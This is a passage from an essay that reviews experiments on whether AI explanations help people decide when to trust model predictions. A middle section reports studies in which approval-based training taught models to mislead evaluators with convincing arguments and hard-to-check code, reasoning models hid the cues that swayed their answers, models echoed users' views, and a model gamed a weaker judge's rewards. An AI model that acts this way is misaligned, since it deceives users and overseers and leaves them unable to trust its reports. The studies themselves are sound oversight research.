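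When explanations cited particular clues in the question, players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. Systems that cite clues may also give better answers or higher confidence scores, so the citations may not have caused the difference. The experiment also had no comparison group that played without explanations. An observer who coded the players' discussions attributed only 4.4% of their revisions to explanations, compared with 54.8% to agreement between the AI systems and 35.0% to the players' own knowledge. Explanations probably played a small part in the teams' success.

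A language model, not the players, assessed the explanations for signs of coherence and understanding. These signs show that the explanations contained information about which answers were right, as premise 2 requires, but that players under time pressure didn't make full use of it.

### A success with logic questions

Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues gives the clearest recent support for premise 3. Eighty university students, in four groups of 20, answered ten difficult LSAT questions with the help of ChatGPT-5, whose predictions were right on six of them. The researchers counted how often students agreed with right predictions, and how often they corrected wrong ones by rejecting the prediction and finding the right answer.

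| | Agreed with right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped students accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. A greater general willingness to follow the model could explain why they accepted more right answers, but not why they corrected more wrong ones. Only students who saw these explanations did better than the model, and even they failed to correct more than half of its wrong predictions.

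This result may be fragile. Each group answered only four questions on which the model was wrong, the same four for everyone, so a few unusually weak explanations could account for much of the improvement. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, which looks like a copying mistake in one of them. Still, the difference in accuracy between the groups is large for an experiment of this size.

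This result also contrasts with what Bansal and colleagues found on LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that earlier experiment, and students did much better with the language model's explanations than with the experts'. The model's explanations may have made the logical steps easier to follow, or the flaws in its arguments for wrong answers may have been easier to notice. We can't tell which from this experiment.

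Cohen and colleagues tested another 100 students on visual puzzles and didn't find the same benefit. Students who read a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of right predictions and corrected 16.2% of wrong ones. Those who saw the probabilities of the possible answers agreed with 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they point in the opposite direction from the LSAT results. A written argument about a written question is probably easier to check than a written description of shapes. The two experiments also used different models, so the task may not be the whole reason for the different results.

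### Why explanations often fail

The maze experiments are the strongest evidence that effort matters, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort and the reward separately, and both changed over-reliance. But a reward won't help people who direct their effort the wrong way. A bonus for accuracy made little difference to the radiologists described earlier, and working harder doesn't by itself stop people from counting the same evidence twice.

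People may also take an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, whatever the explanation contains. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the hotel-review experiment fits this, since highlighting random words raised participants' accuracy almost as much as highlighting influential ones. The model was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more would have helped. Students who became more confident without becoming more accurate may have reacted to explanations similarly.

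Yet adding an explanation doesn't always make people rely on a prediction more. Written directions through a maze didn't make people follow wrong predictions more often than they did without an explanation. The extremely persuasive text in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues didn't significantly raise reliance either, perhaps because readers found its exaggerations unconvincing. The quiz players' preference for quotations suggests that an explanation looks trustworthy because of particular features, not just because it gives reasons.

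Lack of expertise must explain some failures, since people need to know something about the subject to judge a model's reasons. But expertise can't explain the results for beer reviews, which almost anyone can judge, or the success with mazes, which requires no special knowledge. The quiz players were experts and still favoured superficial signs. None of these experiments measured the effect of expertise directly, by giving experts and novices the same explanations on the same task.

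Some researchers attribute these results to the artificial tasks. Most participants were paid volunteers who had no experience with the model and nothing serious to lose. In an early version of the fact-checking experiment, participants often ignored the model and read the documents instead. Warren and colleagues then added a time limit and asked participants whether they would use the model's label, not whether the claim was true. Changes like these improve the test of explanations, but they also make the task less like ordinary work.

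Longer experience may help. Over several rounds, the quiz players got much better at choosing the right AI answer when the two systems disagreed, from 27.1% of the time to 75.0%. They could learn from confidence scores, explanations and the systems' past answers, so it isn't clear how much the explanations contributed. Explanations also worked well in mazes, a highly artificial task, so artificiality alone can't be the reason they fail elsewhere.

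These experiments may even make explanations look better than they would in a hospital, because wrong predictions are common in them: one in five in the mazes, two in five on the LSAT questions and half in the fact-checking task. If the surgeon's model is right 95% of the time, she has to check about 20 predictions to find one error, compared with five in the mazes. She will keep checking only if it is very quick or the errors are very serious.

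## Explanations from models trained on human approval

Developers usually train language models partly on people's approval. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and adjust the language model so its answers score higher. If the answers include reasons, the training shapes those too. LIME's word weights, by contrast, come from a fixed calculation that doesn't depend on whether anyone finds them convincing.

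Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warned against optimising explanations in this way, writing that explanations should serve to inform users, "never to appease or convince them". If developers train a system merely to convince people of a conclusion it has already reached, they are in effect training it to deceive people whenever the conclusion is wrong, even if the system has no intention to deceive. The training may do little harm when the conclusion is right, but users want a correctness assessment because some conclusions are wrong.

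### How rewarding approval changes the reasons

If raters approve a prediction whenever its reasons convince them, a model can gain approval by being right more often or by giving more convincing reasons for the same predictions. On hard questions, giving more convincing reasons may be much easier. Correct predictions tend to have convincing reasons already, so much of the approval a model can still gain is for wrong predictions.

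In this invented example, a model predicts whether each of 100 patients needs an intensive-care bed. It is correct for 80 of them both before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions with convincing reasons | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions with convincing reasons | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Predictions that raters approve | 80 | 94 |
| Chance of being right if the reasons convince | 90% | 81% |

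Before training, convincing reasons multiply the odds that a prediction is right by 2.25. After training, they multiply the odds by about 1.06, so they are almost worthless as evidence. A surgeon who follows a prediction when its reasons are convincing, and chooses the other answer when they aren't, makes 84 right decisions before the training and 78 after it. After the training, she would do better to follow every prediction regardless of its reasons, which gives her 80 right decisions.

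Premise 2, that an explanation carries information about correctness, is nearly false here. Premise 3 fails too if the surgeon judges only how convincing the reasons are. She can do better by checking the reasons against something the training didn't affect, such as the patient's record.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots.

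In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. The researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available, because students in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
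| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The answers themselves were barely more accurate after training. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had noticeable flaws. One began by defending the first answer and ended by defending the second. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable, so readers had fewer contradictions to notice. Incorrect programs became harder to read and could still pass every test that an evaluator wrote.

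Evaluators didn't become careless when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from what the researchers rewarded rather than from training itself.

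The models were much smaller than today's, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The experiment shows that training on approval can make a model's arguments more misleading. It doesn't show that evaluators would have done better without the arguments, because no group saw answers without them.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Many newer language models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Users can read this reasoning, but it may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. Researchers commonly test this by adding a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor's influence.

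Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that when a cue influenced its answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar non-reasoning model. The rate depended heavily on the cue. When a black square marked the suggested answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 25% of the time. When a user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", all the models mentioned this influence very rarely, if at all. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites another test, by Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which reasoning models relied on hints but mentioned them less than 20% of the time.

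The models usually got the questions right without a cue, so when a cue changed their answer, the new answer was usually wrong. A reader would then see an orderly argument for a wrong answer, with no mention of the cue that led to it.

This matters particularly when the cue is the user's own opinion. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that language models often agree with a user's mistaken view and produce plausible reasons for doing so. Suppose the surgeon tells a language model that she expects an operation to last 100 minutes and then asks for its prediction. If it predicts 105, it may be largely repeating her estimate, and adjusting her estimate towards the prediction would count her opinion twice. The model's explanation might mention only the patient's age and medical history, and not her estimate. She can avoid this by asking for the prediction before giving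 her own.

Another kind of test alters the model's written reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. According to the research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but a model may also keep writing long after its answer is settled. A worked solution to a hard problem may therefore be better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a paragraph of reasons for the answer to an easy one.

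Training on approval may explain part of the difference between the models that Chua and Evans compared. DeepSeek-R1's developers rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, whereas developers of older models often used reward models that also scored the reasoning. Chua and Evans didn't have access to those reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to score responses. It gave higher scores to responses that omitted the cue's influence than to ones that mentioned it.

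In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested the effect of such scoring more directly. They asked a language model to choose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone with a particular profession, and told it not to rely on stereotypes. When they generated 16 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, but responses that acknowledged using the profession rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. A reward model's input includes the response but not what caused it, so the model can penalise an admitted violation and miss a hidden one.

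Ferreira and colleagues also tried a remedy. They changed the profession to a neutral word such as "person", recorded whether the answer changed, and gave this information to the reward model. Misleading explanations became less common. The method requires developers to know in advance which part of the input to change, which is easier in an experiment than in a hospital.

### When the model has more information than the reader

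Language models can now be more persuasive than professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In one, AI systems and 56 elite debaters tried to change people's views on British policy. The debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation, raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

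The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers that were no more accurate.

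In the experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more, which suggests that the reader's knowledge matters. But the experiments don't measure how easily an ordinary explanation can make someone believe a wrong prediction, because the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and policy views can't be checked against a correct answer.

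Raters' knowledge also matters during training. Suppose raters approve every right answer. If they catch 90% of wrong answers, a wrong answer is approved only a tenth as often as a right one, so training strongly favours right answers. If they catch only 10%, a wrong answer is approved nine-tenths as often, so the model would gain little approval by becoming more accurate. The more the model knows compared with its raters, the fewer of its wrong answers they are likely to catch.

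Even training that works well can make explanations less useful for finding errors. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 predictions, raters notice 15, and training corrects exactly those. Accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. But the raters accepted the explanations for the other five errors, and a surgeon who knows about as much as they do probably will too. She should give the model's predictions more weight because its record is better, but expect its explanations to help her less in finding the remaining errors.

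In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve difficult mathematics problems and rewarded it when a less capable model judged its answer correct. After a while, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge. Although the judge was a model, it had the same difficulty as a human rater who can't solve the problem herself.

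### Adding a critic

One response is to have the judge read arguments on both sides before deciding. Kenton and colleagues also trained the same model as a critic, which argued that a solution was wrong and received more reward when the judge rejected it. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model using the known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it fell without the critic. Developers who don't have known answers can't tell when to stop training, so this stability matters more to them than the two-point gain in peak accuracy.

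The critic could also exploit the judge's tendency to favour long texts. Without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors fully.

If a critic produced an equally good objection to every prediction, the surgeon would only learn to follow the model less often. Training a critic to win arguments could produce such objections, for the same reason that training a model to win approval produces equally good explanations for every prediction.

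### Debate before human judges

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

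Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants saw a single model argue for one statement, sometimes the wrong one, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. A single model's argument is much like an ordinary written rationale, so the comparison is evidence for showing people both sides.

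The advantage is less certain than these changes suggest. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The groups finished about 9 points apart, a difference that could be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each condition. An accuracy of 57.6% is only slightly better than guessing between two statements.

Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models Carro and colleagues used as a judge, was right about 85% of the time before it read any debate. A person who adopted its answers would have done much better than the people who read the debates. Supporters of debate can reply that it is meant for cases where nobody has a reliable record for deciding whether to trust a model's answer. That describes some future uses of AI, but not a hospital with thousands of recorded operations.

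After reading a debate, people were more often right when they were highly confident. Among all participants who had read a debate on their question, 61.3% of judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about 28% of judgements were that confident. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question after reading the debate brought no further improvement.

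Carro and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments on debate. Short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. Debate did better than a single advocate when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, since each could quote passages that the other had left out. Without hidden information, it didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. Debate may therefore work mainly by giving the judge missing facts, as a good source or quotation can.

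### Rewarding reasons that predict the model's behaviour

Developers could also change what they reward. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded reasoning that helped a reader predict how the model would answer a changed version of the question. For example, if a model said "no" only because the user had suggested that answer, its reasoning scored well when the reader could tell that the model would otherwise have said "yes". The reward didn't depend on whether the reader agreed with the answer.

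On one set of questions, the share of cases in which the reader detected a cue's influence rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether eating her husband's last doughnut was wrong and said she thought it wasn't. Before the training, the model agreed with her and gave its own reasons. Afterwards, it still agreed, but in its reasoning it first argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust the answer to match her view. A reader could now see that the answer deserved little weight, although the answer itself had not improved.

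The gains were much smaller without planted cues. When the changed questions were more varied, the reader's predictions improved by only about 2 points. The training also did little for cues that pointed away from an answer instead of toward one. The experiment used other language models as readers, so it didn't test whether people would notice the same signs.

In *Why2Speak* (2026), rewarding a model for answers that depended on its written reasoning didn't make the reasoning measurably more faithful. One likely reason is that a model could earn the reward if its answers depended on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content.

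A reader may be able to predict a model's answer without being able to predict whether it is wrong. Disclosing a cue, such as a user's guess or a professor's opinion, helps her predict errors only because she can judge for herself whether the cue is good evidence.

A more direct method would reward explanations according to how well their readers tell right predictions from wrong ones. Developers would need many readers and cases with known outcomes. A hospital knows how long an operation lasted as soon as it ends, so it could supply such cases for the scheduling model. For questions that nobody can check, raters would again have only their impression of whether the reasons were good.

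## Whether explanations improve the final decision

Even if an explanation helps the surgeon notice a few more of a model's errors, the hospital might get better decisions another way. Premise 4 requires her decisions with an explained prediction to be better than those the available alternatives would produce. Researchers have compared explained predictions with three alternatives: a person deciding without help, a person deciding with an unexplained prediction, and the model deciding alone.

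### Three comparisons

Suppose a hospital tries four arrangements for deciding which patients need an intensive-care bed.

| Who decides | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 70 |
| Surgeon with predictions | 77 |
| Surgeon with explained predictions | 78 |
| Model alone | 80 |

When the surgeon sees predictions with explanations, she makes eight more correct decisions than she would alone. The predictions account for seven of these and the explanations for one, but a company selling explanations could truthfully advertise all eight. On its own, the model would make two more correct decisions than the surgeon does with its explained predictions.

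The right comparison depends on what the hospital has to decide. If it has no model, it should compare the decisions surgeons make with explained predictions to those they make without help. If it already has a model and is considering adding explanations, it should compare explained predictions with predictions alone, because only that comparison isolates the effect of the explanations. If the law allows the model to decide alone, the hospital should also check whether involving the surgeon improves the results.

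### What explanations add to predictions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI), all of which compared separate groups of people choosing between fixed answers. People given predictions with explanations did much better than people without help (standardised effect 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given predictions alone (0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, about 7,706 participants).

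A standardised effect is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Suppose each person judges 20 cases and gets about 75% of them right. Luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would raise the average by about 0.9 points, from 75.0% to 75.9%. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person with bare predictions about 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if explanations made no difference. An effect of 0.52 would raise the average by about 5 points.

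A gain of 0.9 points could still matter to a hospital that makes thousands of decisions. But the surgeon would have to read about 110 explanations for each extra right decision, and she might use that time better by examining the patients.

The small size of the effect also helps explain why individual experiments disagree. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Most experiments are far smaller, so some will find a benefit and others none, even if explanations work equally well in all of them.

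Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear methods of assigning people to groups or the removal of participants afterwards. The average effect was 0.28 in the experiments at high risk and a statistically non-significant 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) in those at low risk. The low-risk results make a large average benefit unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

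In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar estimate from only nine articles. They found an effect of 0.59 compared with no help and 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) compared with predictions alone. Their analysis and Haag's share some articles, so they don't confirm each other independently. But Haag had three times as many articles and got a much narrower interval around nearly the same figure.

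Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, while some of Haag's prediction-only groups saw a score. If scores help people, explanations may improve decisions by a little more than 0.09 when added to a prediction alone, and by a little less when the prediction already comes with a score.

The effect may also differ greatly from the average in some settings. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations might help a lot in one setting and do a lot of harm in another. In Haag's larger collection, a few unusual results caused most of the variation. When Haag removed five of them, the average was 0.10 and the remaining results varied little more than would be expected by chance.

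### Types of explanation

Haag also compared three types of explanation with predictions alone. The effect was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) for feature attributions, 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for similar past cases and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactuals. Only the interval for feature attributions excludes zero, but the three intervals overlap so much that the differences between types could easily be due to chance.

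Haag explains this with cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when the form of the information suits the task. A counterfactual may help someone explore a problem or learn from it, but imagining a different patient may just be extra work for someone who has to classify cases quickly. If each type of explanation helps with some tasks and hinders with others, the averages will look much the same.

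A simpler reason is that there is too little data on past cases and counterfactuals to reveal a modest difference. Sorting explanations by type may also miss what matters most. If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help when they let people verify an answer, each type will include some that allow this and many that don't.

### Person and model against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to test whether a person and a model together do better than either alone. People with a model did better than people alone, with an effect of 0.64, though this may be too high because there were signs that favourable results were published more often. The person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect of −0.23 (−0.39 to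 −0.07).

Combining people with the model beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the model (0.46), but did worse than the model alone when the model was more accurate (−0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and a model that was right 73% of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, which is less than if they had followed every prediction. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. Since 90% is higher than either people or the model achieved alone, people must have been fairly good at choosing between their own answer and the model's.

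Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a model. That fits the result for bird pictures, but the hotel result may have a simpler cause. People who give too little weight to a model that is much better than they are will do worse than the model, even if they judge its individual predictions well.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected whether people and AI together beat the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might put less emphasis on both and study other things, such as how to divide a task between people and AI. For explanations, this evidence is weaker than Haag's. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, while Vaccaro and colleagues relied partly on comparing experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, and these may also have differed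 in their tasks and models.

### Learning from feedback

People may need practice before they can use explanations well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. In a typical experiment, people judged 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never learned the right answers. Only 10 papers included groups that received feedback on the outcomes.

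When people had explanations but no feedback, they did worse with the model than the better of the two did alone, with an effect of −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the effect was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when the model's explanations are a good guide. For example, a surgeon might learn that the scheduling model's predictions are usually too long when the explanation attributes most of the extra time to an earlier operation.

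The re-analysis can't show that feedback caused the improvement, because none of the experiments varied it. Experiments with feedback might have used easier tasks or less accurate models. Berger and colleagues checked each factor Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same, but the experiments could still differ in other ways. The figure for explanations with feedback also comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and its interval includes zero.

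The re-analysis doesn't isolate the contribution of explanations either, because it compares the person and model together with whichever does better alone, not with a person who has feedback and predictions without explanations. A proper test would randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback.

In the apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the model's weights didn't help people, even though they had practised with feedback.

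Feedback is also harder to get in some jobs than in others. A surgeon can find out how long an operation took, but a loan officer who refuses an applicant never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Trials with professionals

Explanations should be most useful when a model has an obvious fault and its users are trained to recognise it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from patients' records and chest X-rays. They saw some predictions from an ordinary model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

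| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without help |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, which was not significant (−2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, participants would have done about 4 points worse than without help, although the explanations clearly showed signs of the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia from signs of old age, such as bone density. Its explanation highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

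Explanations of an ordinary model's predictions can also add little for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% of the time with the model's predictions. When they also saw heat maps, they were right 88.5% of the time, but this further increase was not significant.

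Such trials are usually too small to detect the effect Haag found. For example, *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) planned for 35 physicians in each group, enough to detect a difference of 16 points. That is a standardised effect of about 0.67, more than seven times Haag's 0.09.

Trials of physicians using language models usually don't isolate the effect of the model's reasons, because a doctor who chats with a model can get its answer and its reasons together. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of these trials. In an early trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed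 better with AI help, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with the model didn't clearly outperform the model alone in either of the two later trials.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4. Each of 101 generalist physicians in the United States received six cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. In a randomly assigned order, the physicians wrote plans with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked. They wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but many AI systems scored higher working alone. When physicians used the model, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. The scoring may exaggerate the gap, since it often counted a step as missing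 when a physician had implied it but not written it down.

### Citations that doctors could check

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which doctors could check the reasons given for a model's answers. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering each question, they saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that the model was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had adopted all its answers.

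The doctors' judgements of the passages were informative. When most of the doctors who rated a question found at least one passage supportive, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. The doctors also followed the model more readily when they judged a passage supportive, whether it was right or wrong:

| | Supportive passage | No supportive passage |
|---|---|---|
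| Only the model was right at first: doctor adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Only the doctor was right at first: doctor kept the answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors lost more right decisions by doubting the model than by deferring to it. When only one side was right at first, the doctors failed to adopt 61 right answers from the model and gave up 17 of their own. Even when no passage supported the model's answer, the model was right in 50 of these disagreements and the doctor in 25. The paper emphasises the danger that a doctor will abandon a right answer because a wrong one seems well supported, which happened 15 times.

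That doesn't mean doctors should follow this model everywhere. The questions came from public collections that the model may have seen in training, and it might do worse with real patients. The study also had no group that saw the answers without the passages, so the passages may not have caused any of the improvement.

### Lay participants, short tasks and weak explanations

Defenders of explanations can argue that most experiments are unfair because they give lay people a brief task and poor explanations. Using lay people probably isn't the main problem, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, and explanations added little for the clinicians and neurosurgeons either. But those professionals saw highlighted images, which don't help much in checking a diagnosis.

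The tasks were short, which is a more serious weakness. A surgeon who uses a model for a year has time to learn which of its explanations deserve attention, while most participants had about 30 cases and no feedback. But after a year of mostly correct predictions, she might also stop reading the explanations. The experiments are too short to show which effect would be stronger.

Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who argue that many experiments give people too little information for even an ideal decision maker to identify the right answer. If so, the participants aren't to blame for failing. But the experiments would still show that the explanations didn't supply the missing information, and people making real decisions about the future often lack enough information too.

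The complaint about weak explanations is partly right. Haag's analysis covers feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals, so it provides little evidence about written reasons from recent language models. In experiments described earlier, highlighted paths through mazes and a language model's arguments about logic questions improved decisions. An average effect of 0.09 doesn't rule out that some explanations work much better. But if explanations help only people who can check the answer or who get prompt feedback, premise 4 is true only in those conditions.

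### More accurate models

Many of the models in these experiments are now old. Predictions shown with explanations should improve decisions more, compared with no help, when the model is more accurate, even if the explanations are useless. A more accurate model also makes fewer errors that a good explanation could expose.

Suppose that, whichever model she uses, the surgeon follows 90% of right predictions and rejects 50% of wrong ones. An excellent explanation raises the second figure to 70% and leaves the first unchanged. When there are only two possible answers, her accuracy would be:

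| Model alone | Surgeon with predictions | Surgeon with explained predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 86% |
| 90% | 86% | 88% |
| 95% | 88% | 89% |

The explanation adds 4 points with the least accurate model but only 1 with the most accurate. With the two better models, the surgeon does worse than the model alone even when she sees the explanation, because she overrides more right predictions than wrong ones. She would gain more by rejecting fewer right predictions, and seeing the model's track record might persuade her to do that as effectively as any explanation.

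The table assumes that she is equally good at spotting every model's errors. If a better model's remaining errors are harder to notice, explanations will help even less. But those errors might also fall on cases where people do well. For example, *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) found that, on chest X-rays of patients who might have a severe form of lung failure, the model was more accurate on the easier images and physicians were more accurate on the difficult ones. Vaccaro and colleagues add that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile, even if she lowers average accuracy, when she prevents rare but disastrous mistakes.

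There may be more room for improvement in writing something, such as a treatment plan, than in choosing an answer, because a doctor can combine the best parts of two plans but has to choose between a yes and a no. In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combining people and AI had an effect of −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for tasks that involved creating something, compared with whichever of the two did better alone. The 0.19 was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly higher than the figure for decisions.

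Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the original plans and the model's advice. But following the advice of the models they tested directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most of these errors were omissions. Explanations are poorly suited to exposing omissions, because a model's reasons for the steps it recommends may not reveal a step it left out.

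## Other ways to set the weight

Explanations leave the surgeon to work out how much weight to give a prediction. A hospital could instead tell her whether she or the model is more likely to be right, or teach her to judge her own ability better. It could also change when and how she sees the prediction, or stop asking her to set the weight.

### Comparing the surgeon's chances with the model's

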